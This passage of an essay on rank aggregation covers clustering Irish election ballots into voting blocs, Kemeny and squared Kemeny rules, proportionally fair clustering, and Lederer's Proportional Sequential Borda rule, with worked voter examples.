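In Dublin West, nine candidates competed for three seats, and the best model by BIC had 15 blocs, ranging from 2 to 10 per cent of the voters. Many of the blocs followed party lines. One supported Fine Gael and Labour, two parties that had governed together and encouraged their voters to rank each other's candidates. Another divided most of its support between Joe Higgins, a Socialist, and Brian Lenihan of the centrist Fianna Fáil. Their parties had little in common, but both men were well known locally, and Gormley and Murphy suspect a geographical explanation.

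Two blocs gave nearly all their support to the two Fianna Fáil candidates. They differed mainly in their next preferences, where one bloc strongly favoured the Progressive Democrats, Fianna Fáil's coalition partner. A clustering with two or three centres would almost certainly merge these blocs.

The contrast between 15 blocs in Dublin West and two or three in Pentland Hills is due in large part to how the analysts chose k. Each additional bloc adds nine parameters to the Irish model, but with nearly 30,000 ballots, it improves the BIC if it makes the ballots about 0.3 per cent more probable on average. Gormley and Murphy also tried choosing the model that best predicted ballots left out of the fit, but this always selected the largest number of blocs they tried. They defend the choice of 15 by arguing that the blocs make political sense. This is weaker support than the Scottish party check,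 because an analyst who knows the candidates can find a political explanation for most combinations of them.

Separating the blocs also changed the estimate of how carefully people vote. With a single group, the estimated power fell to 0.44 at the fourth choice and then rose to 0.94 at the sixth and seventh, as if voters cared about the top and bottom of the ballot but not the middle. With 15 blocs, it stayed at 1 for the first two choices and fell steadily to 0.57 at the fifth and 0.15 at the eighth. At 0.15, a candidate with four times another's weight is only 1.2 times as likely to come next. If lower preferences are this close to random, Kendall distance gives noise a good deal of weight on long ballots, because it counts a disagreement near the bottom as much as one at the top.

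## Whom the group rankings represent

The k-Kemeny problem resembles the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which judges a committee by how highly each voter ranks their favourite member. Chamberlin and Courant (1983) proposed the rule in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* to achieve proportional representation. For the nine voters from the earlier sections (three ABCD, two ABDC, three DCBA and one CDBA), the best committee of two is A and D. Eight voters get their first choice, and the CDBA voter gets their second.

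Representing voters by a ranking is more demanding than representing them by a committee member, because the member only has to be near the top of a ballot, while the ranking has to match all of it. ABCD and ADCB voters can share A as their representative, but they disagree on three of the six pairs of candidates.

Committee members can also argue for the people they represent, and Chamberlin and Courant wanted both deliberations and decisions to be representative. A Kemeny ranking may be one that nobody cast, so there may be no voter who would defend it. An organiser choosing people for a citizens' panel would do better to use medoids, because at least one voter holds each of them.

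### Groups of different sizes

The rankings ABCD and DCBA disagree on every pair, so if each had one vote, every contest would be a tie. Chamberlin and Courant address this problem in committees with weighted voting, which gives more weight to members who represent more voters.

However, weights don't give groups influence in proportion to their size. If ABCD and DCBA have weights of 5 and 4, as in the nine-voter example, ABCD's order wins every pairwise comparison, and the four voters in the other group have no effect on the result. If three groups have 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the weight, any two can outvote the third, so the smallest is as powerful as the others.

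### When a group is entitled to a centre

A small group far from the rest may get no centre near it. In the earlier example with 100 ABCD voters, 100 ABDC voters and one DCBA voter, the best two centres are ABCD and ABDC. The DCBA voter is one of 201 and so has a weak claim to one of only two rankings. But Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019) show in *Proportionally Fair Clustering* that minimising the total distance can also represent large groups poorly.

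Chen and colleagues imagine a city that is building three parks. A third of the residents live in a sprawling suburb, and a third live in each of two dense urban districts close to each other. Building two parks in the suburb and one for the two districts to share minimises the total distance between residents and their nearest parks. Chen and colleagues argue that when n people are served by k centres, any n/k of them are entitled to a centre of their own. They call a set of k centres proportional if no group of at least n/k people would all be closer to some other centre than to their nearest chosen one.

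The same conflict arises with rankings. Suppose four voters cast ABCD, four cast ABDC, two cast DCBA and two cast BCDA. With k = 3, any four of the twelve voters are entitled to a centre.

| Centres | Total distance | Largest distance | Four voters with a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, DCBA, BCDA | 4 | 1 | The ABDC voters, who would prefer ABDC |
| ABCD, ABDC, CDBA | 6 | 2 | None |

The first row is a k-Kemeny solution. The second comes from Greedy Capture, the algorithm in Chen and colleagues' paper. It draws a circle around every possible centre and expands all the circles at the same rate. When a circle contains n/k unassigned voters, the algorithm adopts its centre and assigns those voters to it. The circles of adopted centres keep growing, and any unassigned voters they reach are assigned to those centres. Here the algorithm adopts ABCD and ABDC at radius zero. At radius 2 it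 adopts a ranking such as CDBA, whose circle contains the other four voters.

The critique therefore applies to rankings too, but it is weaker if the rankings only describe the electorate. The proportional solution brings four voters one swap closer to their centre and moves the other four further away by six swaps in total. It also hides that those four disagree with each other on half the pairs. Still, a voter loses little when a summary gets one pair wrong, whereas a resident who shares a distant park has to walk further. The critique is stronger if people have to use the rankings, for instance as the default order of a list.

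Proportionality doesn't help groups smaller than n/k either. Among the 201 voters, a group needs 101 members to make a complaint. The pair ABCD and ABDC is proportional, and so is the pair ABCD and DCBA, so proportionality doesn't determine whether the lone voter should have a centre.

Sometimes no proportional solution exists. Chen and colleagues prove this for distances in general, and a small example shows it for rankings. Suppose three voters cast ABC, BCA and CAB and must share one centre. If the centre is ABC, the other two voters are at distance 2 from it, but both would be at distance 1 from CBA. If the centre is CBA, the ABC and BCA voters are at distances 3 and 1, and moving the centre to BCA would reduce these to 2 and 0. The other four rankings are the same as these two with the candidates relabelled, so whichever centre is chosen, two of the three voters would both be closer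 to another one.

A larger example has four more candidates and three more voters. The first three voters complete their ballots with DEFG. The new voters rank A, B and C in the same three ways but end with GFED, so the two endings divide the voters into two camps of three. With k = 3, any two voters are entitled to a centre. The two endings are six swaps apart, so no ranking can be within two swaps of voters from both camps. One camp therefore has at most one centre within two swaps of any of its voters, and two of its voters have a complaint whichever three rankings the analyst chooses.

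A proportional solution always exists when voters are single-crossing, meaning they can be lined up so that each pair of candidates changes order at most once along the line. The analyst rounds n/k up to a whole number q and uses every qth voter's ballot as a centre. Fewer than q voters then stand between neighbouring centres or beyond the last one. By the triangle inequality, no ranking can be better for voters on both sides of a centre, so fewer than q voters can support any one complaint, which is too few for it to succeed.

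In other cases, Greedy Capture limits how strong a complaint can be. Under any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, no group of n/k voters could all reduce their distances by a factor of more than 1 + √2, about 2.41. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) uses a computer search to prove that no method can guarantee a factor below 2.15 for distances in general. The factor for Kendall distance could be smaller, but the six-voter example shows that it is at least 1.5.

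Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, object that the standard ignores how many centres a large group gets. Suppose 10,000 people share one position, 1,000 share another and k = 11. Giving the larger group one centre and the smaller group ten meets the standard, because everyone has a centre nearby. They propose a stricter standard that gives the larger group ten. The number of centres matters for a panel whose members have one vote each, but in a summary that weights each ranking by its group's size, repeating a ranking adds no information.

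### The total or the largest distance

Minimising the largest distance gives the lone DCBA voter a centre, whereas minimising the total does not. That voter then has five fewer disagreements, but 100 others each have one more, and the result would be the same if there were a million others. Whether to add up everyone's disagreements or consider only the worst-served voter is an ethical choice.

Minimising the largest distance protects the worst-served voter but can still leave a group with a complaint. For the 12 voters above, ABCD, DCBA and BCDA minimise both the largest distance and the total, but the four ABDC voters have a complaint.

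Even with a single centre, voters' distances from it can differ widely, and the total doesn't show this. Kraiczy, Cseh and Manlove (2021), in *On absolutely and simply popular rankings*, give an example with four voters, who cast BADCEF, ABDCFE, BACDFE and ABCDEF. The rankings ABCDEF and BADCFE are both Kemeny rankings, with a total distance of 6. The voters' distances are 2, 2, 2 and 0 from the first and 1, 1, 1 and 3 from the second. Three of the four voters prefer the second, but its largest distance is 3, compared with 2 for the first.

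Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues (2014), in *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem*, suggest considering how evenly a ranking spreads disagreement among the voters. If half the voters choose ABCD and half choose DCBA, every ranking has the same total distance from the voters. Contucci and colleagues prefer the six rankings, including BDAC, that are at distance 3 from every voter. They also tested the idea on 24,921 people's rankings of five jokes. Compared with the result of three common voting rules, a more even ranking reduced the standard deviation of the distances by more than 10 per cent and raised the average distance by about 1 per cent.

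Evenness can't be the only aim. If every voter ranks the candidates ABCD, the ranking DCBA is perfectly even because it is equally bad for all of them. Contucci and colleagues therefore consider only rankings whose average distance from the voters' rankings is close to the minimum.

### One ranking that gives minorities weight

The squared Kemeny rule combines the two aims by minimising the sum of squared Kendall distances. The average squared distance equals the square of the average distance plus the square of the standard deviation, so the rule penalises both a high average distance and large variation between voters' distances. Kemeny proposed it in 1959 alongside the standard Kemeny rule, but later researchers largely ignored it until Lederer, Peters and Wąs revived it in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*.

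Suppose 60 per cent of voters cast ABCDE and 40 per cent cast EDCBA. The Kemeny ranking is the majority's own ballot. The two rankings are 10 swaps apart, and any ranking at distance d from the first is at distance 10 − d from the second, so the average squared distance is

0.6d² + 0.4(10 − d)².

This is 40 at d = 0, 25 at d = 5, and lowest at d = 4, where it is 24. The squared Kemeny rule therefore returns a ranking that agrees with the majority on six pairs and with the minority on four.

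Young and Levenglick's characterisation of the Kemeny rule uses a condition about majorities. Lederer, Peters and Wąs replace it with a requirement for cases where voters cast only two different rankings: of the pairs the two rankings order differently, the result must agree with each group on a share proportional to the group's size. Only the squared Kemeny rule satisfies this requirement together with neutrality, consistency and a technical continuity condition.

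A proportional split of the pairs still allows many different rankings. Twenty rankings are four swaps from ABCDE, and each of the five candidates comes first in at least one of them. The twenty include BCDEA, where A is last, and EABCD, where A is second.

With more than two different rankings, the squared Kemeny rule can ignore a minority completely. In an example from *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025), 10 per cent of voters cast ABCDE, and AEDCB, BEDCA and CDEBA have 30 per cent each. The squared Kemeny ranking is EDCBA, the reverse of the smallest group's ballot, although a proportional ranking would agree with that group on one of the ten pairs of candidates.

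Lederer's alternative, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, gives every ranking at least its share of the pairs, rounded down. Each ranking starts with a budget equal to its share of all the pairs. The rule fills the places from the top, each time choosing the remaining candidate with the highest Borda score, with rankings weighted by their remaining budgets. It then deducts a total equal to the number of candidates still to be ranked below that place, taking from each ranking's budget in proportion to how much the ranking contributed to the chosen candidate's score. For the 60–40 electorate, the rule works as follows.

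| Place | Budget of ABCDE voters | Budget of EDCBA voters | Winner | Price and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | A | 4, ABCDE voters |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | E | 3, EDCBA voters |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | B | 2, ABCDE voters |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | D | 1, EDCBA voters |

C comes last. The result, AEBDC, is one of the 20 squared Kemeny rankings.

Another standard applies to the top places instead of the pairs, which makes sense for a shortlist that people read from the top. If 60 per cent of voters rank A first, they deserve one of the first two places, so A should be first or second. AEBDC meets this requirement, but BCDEA fails it because it puts A last. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends such guarantees to groups that don't fully agree on a set of favourites. The group loses at most one place for each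 outside candidate who disrupts the agreement.

AEBDC is a fair compromise, but it describes the voters poorly because every voter disagrees with it on at least four of the ten pairs. The rankings ABCDE and EDCBA, with their weights, describe this electorate exactly.

### When to use one ranking and when to use several

A single ranking is useful when a group will make one choice but doesn't yet know which candidates will be available. Lu and Boutilier (2010), in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, give the example of a hiring committee that makes offers down its list until someone accepts. They assume that each candidate drops out independently with the same probability p, and look for the ranking that minimises the expected number of voters who don't get their favourite available candidate.

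For the 60–40 electorate, ABCDE is the best ranking whatever the value of p, because it always selects the majority's favourite among the available candidates. If A turned the job down, AEBDC would give it to E, whom 60 per cent of the committee ranked last. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* also uses a hiring committee as an example, but argues that the committee's ranking should reflect the department's different interests. That argument is more convincing when there are several posts to fill. With two posts, AEBDC appoints A and E, each camp's first choice.

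Under Lu and Boutilier's criterion, the Kemeny ranking is close to optimal when nearly every candidate is likely to drop out, because the whole order then matters. When dropouts are rare, it can be almost twice as bad as the best ranking. Suppose ten voters cast CBAD, ten cast DBAC and 19 cast ABCD. The Kemeny ranking is BACD, because majorities prefer B to every rival, but nobody ranks B first. If all four candidates are available, choosing B leaves all 39 voters without their favourite, while choosing A leaves only 20 without theirs.

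Several rankings are more useful than one when different people can use different rankings. A hotel website could offer a few default orders and let each customer choose the closest, which is exactly the situation the k-Kemeny objective models. Several rankings also suit a survey report or a study of voting blocs, which aims to show what views people hold and how common each one is. If all the voters have to make a single choice together, the rankings don't determine how much weight each group's view should have.
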